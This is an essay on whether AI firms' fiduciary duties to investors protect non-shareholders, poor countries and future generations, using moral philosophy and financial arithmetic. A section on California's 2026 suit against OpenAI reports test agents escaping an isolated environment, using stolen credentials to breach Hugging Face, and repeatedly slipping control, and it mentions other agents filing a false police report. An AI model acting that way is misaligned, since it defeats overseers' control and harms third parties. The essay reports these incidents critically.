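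Under the investor argument, everyone who owns no shares is only a vicarious beneficiary of the firm's duty to its investors. But Cardozo's reason for rejecting Palsgraf's claim would not help an AI firm. He thought the guard could not have foreseen that a small parcel wrapped in newspaper would put her in any danger, whereas a firm that warns buyers of its shares about catastrophe has foreseen the danger.

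### The villager as evidence

Suppose a woman who farms outside a village and owns no shares would die if somebody used an AI laboratory's model to build and release a pathogen. If the laboratory has a duty only to its investors, its board can still consider her death, but only as evidence of what investors might lose. The board might use deaths in her village to estimate how fast the pathogen would spread, how long ports would stay shut or what the lawsuits would cost. Miners watched canaries for a similar reason, because a bird's collapse was a sign of bad air. If the board's analysts found a better way to estimate investors' losses, they could stop considering her death.

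Suppose a member of the public writes to an AI laboratory and tells it to stop a training run. If the directors recognised a duty to her, they would have to halt the run or explain to her why they may continue. If they recognised a duty only to investors, they could reasonably treat her letter as just information about possible losses. On that view, if the run went ahead and led to the deaths of her children, the directors would owe an apology to the shareholders, not to her. They might pay her to avoid an expensive trial, but they would not be making amends. She also could not release them from a duty, as shareholders could by a unanimous vote, because they would owe her none.

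### A catastrophe that leaves the portfolio untouched

A hedge is a holding that gains value when others lose it, and a fully hedged portfolio would keep its total value in a catastrophe. Suppose an outbreak kills 200,000 people. Airlines, hotels and insurers lose $60 billion of market value, while the makers of vaccines, masks and video-conferencing software gain $60 billion. The total value of an index fund that owns the same fraction of each company doesn't change.

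Such a fund gains from caution only if B, the damage that other companies avoid, is greater than C, the cost to the AI firm. Here B is zero, so if halting the training run would cost the firm even a dollar of value, its investors do better if the run continues. The investor argument therefore provides no reason to object to 200,000 deaths, and even gives the managers a slight reason to risk them.

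Rosenbacke and colleagues told the large funds that they have no hedge. That is true for the largest catastrophes, because nobody can collect on a contract after the institution that owes the money has collapsed. But a smaller catastrophe can kill many people without doing lasting harm to the stock market. More than 350,000 Americans died of covid-19 in 2020. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by a third in the spring but finished the year about 16 per cent up, with a great deal of help from the government and the central bank.

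Some investors would be among the dead, as a defender may point out, and this gives the managers a reason to object. But trustees look after a pension fund's money, and a member's claim not to be killed has nothing to do with her pension. A farmer with no money in the fund has the same claim, so a defender who counts investors' lives has no good reason to leave out anyone else's.

### Risks that come to nothing

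A laboratory that takes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe will probably avoid one, and it is then less clear that the laboratory has wronged anyone. The same doubt arises about a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger as the target. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, has argued that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm. That seems right about the stranger, whose life goes on exactly as it would have otherwise.

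John Oberdiek disagrees in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He thinks a person's autonomy depends on having an adequate range of acceptable options, and that imposing a risk on her takes some of them away. If a landowner sets traps along a path, a walker loses the option of a safe walk there, even if she doesn't know about the traps and happens to miss them.

But traps are really there, whereas the chamber was empty, so it is hard to name an option that the sleeper lost. Oberdiek's answer depends on treating risk as relative to evidence. When the man pulled the trigger, the evidence supported a one-in-six chance of death, and people have to judge their options by evidence because they can't see how things will turn out. Someone could accept this and still doubt that an option closed only relative to the evidence was really closed.

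The example of the nurse and the medical file suggests a simpler argument. If people can be wronged without being harmed, nobody has to show that the sleeper was harmed, only that he had a claim against the man gambling with his life. Most people would agree that he did, whether or not the chamber was loaded. If he had woken while the man was spinning the cylinder, he could have demanded that the man stop, and "nothing bad has happened yet" would not have been an adequate reply. Nobody would survive the worst catastrophes to complain afterwards, so the demand has to be made beforehand.

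### Why driving is still allowed

If everyone has a claim against risks they haven't agreed to, driving looks impermissible, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger and few pedestrians have consented. Any account of imposed risk has to explain why driving is acceptable and Russian roulette isn't. Oberdiek and many others look for the explanation in contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

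Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Unlike Gauthier's bargainers, the people in Scanlon's theory want to justify themselves to one another, so someone with nothing to offer has as much standing to object as anyone else. We find the right principles by comparing complaints one person at a time, so a million mild headaches don't outweigh one death, because no one with a headache has a complaint as strong as the person who would die.

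In 1998 Scanlon thought that a low probability of harm does not weaken the complaint of the person who would suffer it, and affects only how much care others must take. This view makes driving hard to defend, because in a large country cars are practically certain to kill somebody, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Scanlon could reply that careful drivers have done everything a reasonable principle requires, but he later changed his mind and accepted that a low probability can weaken the complaint.

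Johann Frick defends the revised position in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If doctors choose the second vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and afterwards each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had. But beforehand, the second vaccine offers every child the better prospect, and a parent who cared only about his own child would choose it. Frick concludes that the doctors can justify the second vaccine to each child.

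Driving passes the same test. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one in 8,500 of the population, and most people would still accept that risk rather than live without ambulances, buses and deliveries. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, adds a fairness condition. He thinks people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition, because most motorists are also pedestrians, and the law requires them to pass a driving test, maintain their brakes and carry insurance.

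The farmer's relation to the laboratory is different. She does nothing that endangers its directors. There is no agreed estimate of the risk, and the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover it. Whether the run benefits her depends on her circumstances. She may have no reasonable objection if the model leads to medicines that reach her village and lower her chance of an early death by more than the run raises it. But the laboratory would have to show that this was true of her, not just of the average person.

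Frick also has to address a more troubling case, in which a city plans to choose a few residents by lot for lethal medical experiments. Before the draw, the plan raises everyone's life expectancy. He replies that a plan carried out in stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and once the lottery has picked a victim, nobody can justify the experiment to her. A laboratory would face a similar test if its results showed halfway through a run that the danger fell mainly on one group, such as people with weak immune systems. It could no longer justify the run to them by citing the odds they had faced at the start.

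Frick's approach is less protective when a risk is spread thinly. In the earlier example, halting the run costs investors $2 billion and removes a one-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that would kill 200,000 people. If the victims could be any of 8 billion people, each faces a one-in-four-million chance of death. American regulators value small reductions in risk at roughly $10 million for each death avoided, which makes halting worth $2.50 to each person. If 100 million investors share the cost, each loses $20. Because Frick's approach compares one person's complaint with one other person's, the investor has the larger complaint, even though the run would cause an expected 2,000 deaths, and avoiding them is worth $20 billion by the same measure.

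That is a bad result, and it arises because the method doesn't add up complaints. Frick doesn't treat justifiability to each person as the whole of morality, so he can let the number of deaths count separately. The problem also disappears for the catastrophes people fear most. If the same one-percentage-point risk were of killing everyone, each person would face a 1 in 100 chance of death, and no investor's $20 could justify that.

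### What investors have agreed to

An investor who buys shares in an AI firm can read about the risks in the prospectus first, gets paid for bearing them, and can sell if she changes her mind. If the shares are expected to return three percentage points a year more than a safe bond, a $10,000 holding earns her an extra $300 in an average year. A farmer who owns no shares gets no prospectus or extra return, and she can't sell her exposure to a pandemic.

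Real investors' consent is less clear than this. A teacher whose pension fund tracks an index has probably never seen the prospectus and may be unable to leave the fund. Selling a share also does nothing to reduce the danger, and the seller remains exposed to it. The teacher has agreed to risk her money, but she has no more agreed to risk being killed in a catastrophe than the farmer has.

Investors still have a strong complaint if managers lie to them or squander their money. But it is odd to object to a catastrophe chiefly because of their financial losses, since investors did more than the other victims to accept the risk of loss.

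### Duties that are not fiduciary

A manager might accept all this and still say that the government's job is to protect the public, while his is to serve the people who entrusted him with their money. The business philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster addressed this position in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991). Stakeholders are people who can affect a company or are affected by its decisions, such as employees, customers and neighbours.

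Goodpaster rejects two ways of taking stakeholders into account. In the first, managers consider them strategically, because angry neighbours or regulators can cost the firm money. He thinks this approach has no ethical content. It is also how the investor argument treats the farmer. In the second, managers act as fiduciaries for all stakeholders alike. Goodpaster thinks this betrays the shareholders, who have a special claim to the managers' loyalty.

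Goodpaster's own view is that managers have a fiduciary duty to shareholders and ordinary moral duties to everyone else, such as duties not to injure, coerce or cheat them. He bases the limit on the fiduciary duty on an old legal rule that nobody can give what he does not have. For example, someone who buys a stolen bicycle doesn't own it, because the thief had no title to pass on. Similarly, Goodpaster argues that investors cannot expect managers to act against the community's reasonable ethical expectations, because those expectations bind the investors too.

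So the farmer doesn't have to be one of the laboratory's beneficiaries. Its managers may ignore her when they decide what to build and what to charge, but they may not risk her life for profit. Shareholders can't authorize them to do so, because the shareholders had no right to risk her life either. This limit is stricter than Anthropic's legal duty to balance interests, because managers may not weigh it against profit.

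John Boatright objected in 1994 that shareholders are less special than Goodpaster supposes. Most of them bought their shares from other shareholders, have never dealt with the managers, and can protect themselves by selling. He concluded that managers' fiduciary duties to them rest on public policy. If he is right, Goodpaster's case for loyalty to shareholders is weaker, but the duties to third parties are unaffected. It is harder to say whose expectations count. The community around a laboratory in San Francisco might tolerate a risk that falls mainly on villages elsewhere, so the farmer's claim is more secure if it rests on what the laboratory could justify to her.

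### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for endangering the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the People of the State of California as plaintiff and the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

The case centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents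 took part over roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them, and ignored or missed several weeks of signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public about its precautions. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

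The known damage in July was modest. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability. Hugging Face found that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Much of California's case therefore concerns the risk of future harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the state's fear that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions.

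The California Attorney General describes those at risk as governments, businesses, civil society organisations and members of the public who rely on internet-connected computers. They are at risk whether or not they own shares in OpenAI. He argues that they should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That cost is an externality, and they bear it even if no further attack occurs, much as Oberdiek's walker has to take a longer path once she learns about the traps.

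Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others. The right belongs to the public in common, so respecting it is not quite the same as fulfilling a set of duties to each endangered person. Darwall's theory allows for such a right, because he thinks members of the moral community can hold a wrongdoer to account as its representatives, in addition to whatever the victim may demand.

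A private person has a harder time in court. To sue over a public nuisance in California, she generally has to show a special injury of her own, and to sue under the Unfair Competition Law she must have lost money or property. The Unfair Competition Law requirement applies to the four nonprofits behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They cite incidents that include access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. An endangered person who has lost nothing yet could not bring a claim like theirs, although on Wallace's or Scanlon's view she may already have a moral claim.

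Bonta seeks remedies that partly match what a wronged person could demand. He wants court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution of money or property it improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but courts can instead count violations by the number of people deceived, which can produce a far larger total. Barmann reports that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief.

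OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from its instructions or goals) seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which the company says it has published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information.

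The point about other laboratories may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI owed the public any less care. Notifying the affected organisations is more relevant, because it treats the company as accountable to them.

The case has barely begun. Bonta was still explaining it in his weekly newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and there is no news of a ruling. His allegations are unproven, and proving them would not settle the moral question, since a legislature can prohibit conduct that wrongs nobody and permit conduct that wrongs many people. Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's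 Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Even if a judge decides that nuisance law doesn't cover testing AI models, the people whose systems OpenAI's agents entered will have the same moral complaint.

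## Non-investors and the global poor

California's attorney general can sue on behalf of Californians, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill live in other countries and own no shares, and few have a government that could hold an American laboratory accountable. Like the farmer whose death mattered only as evidence, they count by proxy under the investor argument, meaning that their interests matter only if they affect someone else or someone else cares about them. Leaving aside investors who care about the poor for their own sake, the interests of the poor matter only through their effect on investors' money.

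### Kant's dog

Kant thought that animals count in roughly this way. In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. Kant held that we have duties only to beings who can reason, so the man breaks no duty to the dog. But he ought to look after it anyway, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant made this a duty to oneself, because cruelty dulls the sympathy with suffering that a person needs to treat others well. He thought that even gratitude to an old horse is strictly a duty the owner has to himself.

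Critics have objected in two ways. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that killing animals makes people more likely to kill people. He asked why it would if killing animals were perfectly all right in itself, and whether butchers commit more murders than other people who keep knives around. The other objection applies even if cruelty to dogs always leads to cruelty to people. Most of us think kicking a dog is wrong partly because it hurts the dog.

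Both objections also apply to the investor argument if non-investors replace the dog. Kant would have rejected the comparison, since he thought every human being has a direct claim on everyone else. His indirect duty also holds more reliably than the investor argument, because he thought cruelty always damages the cruel person's character, whereas five thousand deaths in a remote district may not affect any share price.

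### The weight of a loss

Let V be the value of investors' portfolio if a particular person comes to no harm, and V′ its value if she suffers some loss. Under the investor argument,

weight of her loss = V − V′.

The weight is the sum of *h* × *d* over all companies in the portfolio, where *h* is the fraction of a company that the portfolio owns and *d* is how much her loss lowers that company's value.

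Her loss can therefore have zero weight in two ways. A farmer who eats what she grows and trades only with her neighbours might die without any company losing money, so *d* is zero everywhere. The death of a seamstress in a family workshop costs the business money, but no fund owns a share of it, so *h* is zero. The weight can also be negative. If the farmer's death lets a listed mining company mine her land, her death counts as a gain in the formula.

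Under the formula, an investor's own death also matters only to the extent that companies lose her work or her purchases, because her heirs inherit her shares.

### Who owns financial assets

In the United States, where share ownership is unusually common, 56 per cent of families owned stock in 2025, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 per cent in 2022. Only 19 per cent owned shares directly in 2025. These figures come from Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026), which uses the survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

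Most of those families own very little stock. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest tenth of households held 88 per cent of the stocks and mutual funds that Americans own outside pensions and retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026). The next four tenths held 11 per cent and the bottom half 0.6 per cent. Including retirement accounts lowers the richest tenth's share to about 82 per cent.

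The figure for the bottom half is uncertain. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* put it at 1.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice the figure three months later. Share sales by poorer Americans probably don't explain so large a drop. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the bank surveys families only every three years and projects the quarterly figures from the latest survey, so the drop may just be a correction to the estimates. Either way, the bottom half owns about 1 per cent of the total.

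The richest tenth of people worldwide own 75 per cent of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. People in the poorest half own about €6,500 ($7,550) each on average, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). That average covers four billion people, many of whom own far less. It also includes houses, land and animals, so their shareholdings must be smaller still.

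Pensions do little to change this in the poorest countries. In most of them, fewer than one worker in ten pays into a pension scheme, because most people farm or work informally. The schemes often hold mainly government bonds. Hundreds of millions of people are therefore non-investors in the full sense, with no meaningful financial assets, either of their own or held for them.

### How much climate damage index funds bear

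None of this would make the proxy inaccurate if funds owned the same share of every country's economy, because they would then lose as much from a loss in Chad as from a loss of the same size in Switzerland. Universal owners supposedly come close to that. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) tested the idea on climate change, using BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on a stock market), which together held $1.4 trillion.

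He first looked at where the funds' companies are incorporated. India, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East have 52 per cent of the world's people and produce 15 per cent of its output, but companies from those regions made up less than 3 per cent of the funds' assets. This understates the funds' exposure, since an American company may sell a great deal in Brazil. So he next worked out where each company earns its revenue and assigned each fund its share of that revenue. The four regions' share rose to 8 per cent, still only about half their share of world output.

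Tallarita used the economist Richard Tol's estimates of how much each country will suffer from carbon emissions to convert the funds' revenues into climate damage. He then compared the funds with a hypothetical neutral fund whose revenues are spread across countries in proportion to their share of world output. India, for example, provided about 1 per cent of the real funds' revenues and 3 per cent of world output, so the funds bear roughly a third as much of India's damage as a neutral fund of the same size would. They bear more than the neutral fund does in North America and Europe, but this offsets little of the shortfall elsewhere, because Tol expects the United States to suffer only 0.6 per cent of the world's damage, against 23.9 per cent for India and 30.4 per cent for Africa. Worldwide, the funds bear less than half of what Tallarita calls their "fair share".

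That result means that if a neutral fund owned 1 per cent of the world economy and bore 1 per cent of climate damage, a BlackRock fund of the same size would bear less than half of 1 per cent. People could easily misread it to mean that index funds bear nearly half of all climate damage.

The estimate of the bias depends heavily on Tol's country figures. Tallarita says that another set, by Katharine Ricke and colleagues, would make the bias somewhat smaller. A third set, from Nordhaus, would shrink the bias further, because it assigns 15 per cent of the damage to the United States, 9 per cent to India and only 3 per cent to Africa. The direction of the bias is more certain than its size, since almost all economists agree that poorer countries are more vulnerable.

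Tallarita is too generous to the funds in another respect, as he acknowledges. For simplicity, he assumes that companies bear all the social costs of climate change wherever they do business, but a company can move its offices away from a rising sea while its neighbours stay and get flooded. Smallholders grow 90 per cent of Nigeria's rice, wheat and several other crops, and no stock index includes their farms. Even in the United States, listed companies accounted for just over a quarter of GDP in 2019. He also cites a projection that climate change will affect poor countries disproportionately through deaths, and rich ones largely through the cost of adapting. Deaths among people who buy little from large companies barely affect a fund, so funds probably bear a smaller share of the social costs than he calculates.

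His figures don't carry over directly to AI, because the size and direction of the bias depend on the type of catastrophe. An attack on payment systems and power grids would do most of its financial damage in rich countries, where the funds are overexposed, so they might bear a disproportionately large share of it. An epidemic that spread fastest where hospitals are scarce would be more like climate change.

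### An outage and an epidemic

Suppose a laboratory finds two weaknesses in a model shortly before releasing it. One could let attackers shut down payment systems across the rich world for several weeks. The other could help someone start an epidemic in the poorest countries. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose also that the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below the true total, and that investors as a group own all of them.

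The outage, Event A, costs 2 per cent of market value, or $2 trillion, and kills nobody. The epidemic, Event B, costs 0.1 per cent, or $100 billion, and kills 5 million poor people. By the investor argument, A is therefore twenty times worse than B. If the engineers have time to fix only one weakness, and either repair would lower the chance of the corresponding event by one percentage point, fixing the first would save investors an expected $20 billion. Fixing the second would save them an expected $1 billion and also save an expected 50,000 lives, but under the investor argument those lives matter only through their effect on the $1 billion.

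In this example each death counts for $20,000, since $100 billion divided by 5 million is $20,000. Anyone who gives a life some value of its own has to add it to the market loss. If that value is *v*, Event B is worse than Event A when

$100 billion + 5 million × *v* > $2 trillion,

that is, when *v* is more than $380,000. At the $10 million that American regulators use, the epidemic is about 25 times worse than the outage.

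But governments don't put the same price on every life. The $10 million comes from what Americans will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If a typical American would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The average American income is about $85,000 a year. If a farmer who earns $850, a hundredth of that, would give up the same fraction of her income for the same reduction in risk, she would pay $10, which puts the value of her life at $100,000. To reach $380,000, she would have to pay $38, more than two weeks' income.

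| Value given to each death | Event A | Event B | Worse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond market losses | $2 trillion | $0.1 trillion | A, by 20 times |
| $100,000 (in proportion to income) | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | A, by about 3 times |
| $380,000 | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | Equal |
| $10 million (the American figure for everyone) | $2 trillion | $50.1 trillion | B, by about 25 times |

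If the value assigned to a life rises in proportion to income, the outage still counts as the worse event whenever the victims earn less than about $3,230 a year. Using lost earnings instead gives poor people an even lower value, because forty years at $850 a year comes to $34,000.

If the value of a life rose only with the square root of income, the farmer's life would be valued at $1 million and the epidemic would instead be the worse event. But one American's death would still count for as much as ten deaths in her village. Any value that rises with income has some effect of this kind, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want to live. Tallarita makes the same point about climate policy, arguing that because money matters more to poorer people, richer people will pay more for a measure that benefits both equally.

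In the 1990s, a chapter written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cited estimates that valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at a tenth of that or less. India's government objected strongly. Defenders of the figures replied, correctly, that they measured willingness to pay, not human worth, but that is a poor defence of using them to decide whose deaths to prevent. A national government that uses such figures can at least say that it is spending its own citizens' money and should respect how they would spend it. The laboratory, by contrast, would be using the farmer's poverty as a reason to leave her in danger that it had created.

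A defender of the investor argument could rank the two events sensibly by adding a flat $10 million for every death. But the argument would then no longer be about harm to investors, since almost all the weight of Event B would come from other people's deaths.

### Growth, disorder, pensions and extinction

Investors may have more at stake in poor people's lives than the example allows, because poor people are also consumers and will buy more as they grow richer. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that the poorest half of the world accounted for 12 per cent of consumer spending in 2025, up from 7 per cent in 2000. A company that hopes to sell phones and medicines to these four billion people has a reason to want them to survive and prosper.

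That is true, but it gives each of them very little weight. Five million people are about an eighth of 1 per cent of the poorest half, and their spending is about 0.015 per cent of the world's. If share prices fell in proportion, investors would lose $15 billion, or $3,000 for each death, so the $100 billion in the example was generous. By the same calculation, five million deaths in the richer half would cost investors more than seven times as much. Some of the children who died might have become engineers or founded companies, but any profits from that would be decades away, and investors discount distant profits heavily.

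Another reply is that the suffering of the poor also harms investors. Epidemics and extreme inequality can bring riots, coups, defaults and mass migration, and a fund that holds assets everywhere can't avoid them all. This reply has some merit, but the Ebola epidemic of 2014 suggests that investors may become concerned late. American airline shares fell that October, after doctors in Dallas diagnosed the disease in a man who had flown from Liberia. By then it had killed more than 3,000 people in West Africa. Shares in a maker of protective suits rose sharply, and the S&P 500 ended the year up by about 11 per cent.

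Investors who fear disorder also want the cheapest way to keep it from reaching them, which might be a vaccine or might be a closed border and well-paid riot police. Like the bargainers in theories of mutual advantage, they have most reason to look after people who can cause trouble, and the victims of an epidemic are often too ill, too scattered or too far away to cause any.

Campaigners often point to pensions instead. Sierra Club's *The Long Term Will Be Decided Now* (2025) warns that climate change threatens the retirement funds on which millions of people depend. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, says in *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States* that the number of American households that own funds has grown from 50.6 million to 76 million in two decades. Its *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025) puts the share at 56.4 per cent of households,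 but attributes part of the recent increase to a change in survey method.

"Investors" includes many teachers and bus drivers as well as bankers. But the latest Fed survey gives little sign that wealth is spreading. Overall stock ownership slipped, while the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31 per cent to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Investors' losses are also measured in dollars, so a family with $2,000 in a retirement account adds very little to the total.

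Public funds can give people a stake in investments even if they have never saved anything. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian. Nigeria's sovereign fund has a few billion dollars for more than 200 million people. Public ownership on the Norwegian scale would make everyone in a country an investor, but most countries that could afford it are not the ones where people are poorest.

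The best reply is that the largest catastrophes would harm everyone. An AI system that killed all of humanity would kill rich and poor alike and make every portfolio worthless. A laboratory that refused to risk this for its investors' sake would protect non-investors just as fully. For decisions about extinction alone, then, harm to investors is a proxy that at least favors the right choice.

Investor losses are still the wrong measure of how bad a catastrophe is. They can't exceed the total value of the markets, so in the example the end of humanity counts as a $100 trillion loss, or $12,500 for each of 8 billion people. Each death in the epidemic counted for more than that. A lesser catastrophe that destroyed the world's stock markets and killed 2 billion people would count the same as extinction, so the other 6 billion deaths would add nothing. Most of a laboratory's decisions are about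 smaller dangers, such as which weakness to fix before a release. In those decisions, using investor losses as a proxy can steer effort away from the people who already have the least protection.

### If everyone owned an equal share

All these replies address the complaint that investors' losses are an inaccurate proxy for everyone's losses. They don't address the complaint about the dog, which is that someone whose interests count only through another's has the wrong kind of standing even when the proxy is accurate. The two complaints are hard to separate in practice, because the proxy also undercounts the losses of the people who depend on it.

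Dividing the world's shares equally among 8 billion people would give each person $12,500 of stock and leave no non-investors, but it wouldn't change the ranking of the two events. The outage would cost each person $250 and the epidemic would cost each survivor about $12.50, so the formula would still rate the outage twenty times worse. The formula depends on what companies lose, and they lose little when someone who buys little dies, no matter who owns the companies.

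To make the proxy accurate, we also have to equalise incomes. The World Inequality Lab calculates that the world's income, divided equally, would give each person about €1,200 a month. Suppose everyone earns and spends that amount, so that a death in a village costs companies as much as one in San Francisco, and suppose, implausibly, that this cost is $10 million. The epidemic would then lower market value by $50 trillion, and a board that looks only at the share price would rank the two events correctly.

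Suppose this laboratory is about to do something that will kill one man. According to the investor argument, it should stop because his death would cost the shareholders $10 million, or about an eighth of a cent each. As a shareholder, he has the same complaint about an eighth of a cent as everyone else, and his daughter will inherit his shares. The argument gets the total right but leaves out what the man himself would lose.

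A defender might answer that the laboratory's reason doesn't matter, since it will stop anyway. We often use proxies without insulting anyone. A doctor reads a thermometer to find out how ill a child is, and the child has no reason to object. But the doctor reads it because she cares about the child, and if it broke, she would look for another way to tell. A laboratory could likewise use share prices to gauge how much harm it might do to people, and in this imaginary world they would be an excellent gauge. Its reason for stopping would then be the harm to people. If the investors' losses are themselves the reason, a share price that doesn't fall when people die isn't a faulty gauge, and nobody has cause to replace it.

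Equal ownership does give the man something valuable. As a shareholder he can expect the managers' loyalty, and they can't claim unanimous consent to a gamble without his vote. This is the closest the investor argument comes to treating him as someone the laboratory must answer to. But he has this protection only while he owns his share, and he can sell it. Suppose he sells it to pay for his daughter's $12,500 operation. The managers no longer owe him anything as an investor, but they have just as much reason not to kill him as they did before the sale.

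## Future people

A board that considered only investors' losses would still try to prevent human extinction if it were imminent. But an AI firm can also make choices whose worst effects take decades to arrive. It might publish a method that becomes lethal only once the necessary equipment is cheap, or help give AI systems powers that people can't later take back. How much the board would sacrifice to prevent extinction in fifty or a hundred years depends on how much investors value returns that far in the future.

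### Present value

The present value of a future payment is the sum someone would accept today instead. If an investor can earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere, $100 now becomes $107 in a year, so $107 due in a year has a present value of $100. A payment of *X* due in *t* years is worth *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which investors mark down future money. They do so partly because they could use the money in the meantime and partly because it might never arrive.

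A share price is, in theory, the present value of everything the company will pay its owners. Suppose that companies pay out all their earnings, starting with *D* next year, and that these earnings grow at a yearly rate *g*. The price today is then

*P* = *D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *D*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *D*/(*r* − *g*),

as long as *r* is greater than *g*. After *T* years, yearly earnings will have grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*T*, and so will the price. Dividing that later price by (1 + *r*)^*T* converts it to today's money. The share of today's value that comes from earnings after year *T* is therefore

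((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*.

If earnings grow by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 7 per cent, the rate Condon used for climate damage, a portfolio worth $100 today will be worth $269 in fifty years, but that $269 is worth only $9.14 now. So if investors learned that humanity was certain to die out in fifty years, and that business would continue as usual until then, they would lose about 9 per cent of their portfolio. If extinction were a hundred years away, they would lose less than 1 per cent, an amount share prices often move in a day.

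The payment-system outage in the earlier example would kill nobody and cost investors $2 trillion of their $100 trillion. By the same calculation, certain extinction in a hundred years would cost them $835 billion. If a laboratory could lower the chance of only one of these events by a percentage point, choosing the outage would save investors an expected $20 billion, compared with $8.4 billion for extinction, so a board that went by investors' losses would choose the outage.

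The result is very sensitive to the discount rate, as the formula shows when earnings grow by 2 per cent:

| Discount rate | Share of today's value from earnings after year 50 | After year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 23% | 6% |
| 4% | 38% | 14% |
| 3% | 61% | 38% |

The board's priorities change once the discount rate exceeds about 6 per cent, because a few weeks of failed payments then matter more to investors than the extinction of humanity a century from now.

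### Leases of 99 and 999 years

Few investments reveal how much people will pay for income a century away. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) estimates this from home prices in Britain and Singapore. Some buyers there get a freehold, which lasts forever. Others get a leasehold, which they pay for in advance and can resell, but which ends after a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years. If two homes are otherwise identical, the difference in price is what buyers will pay for the years after the lease runs out.

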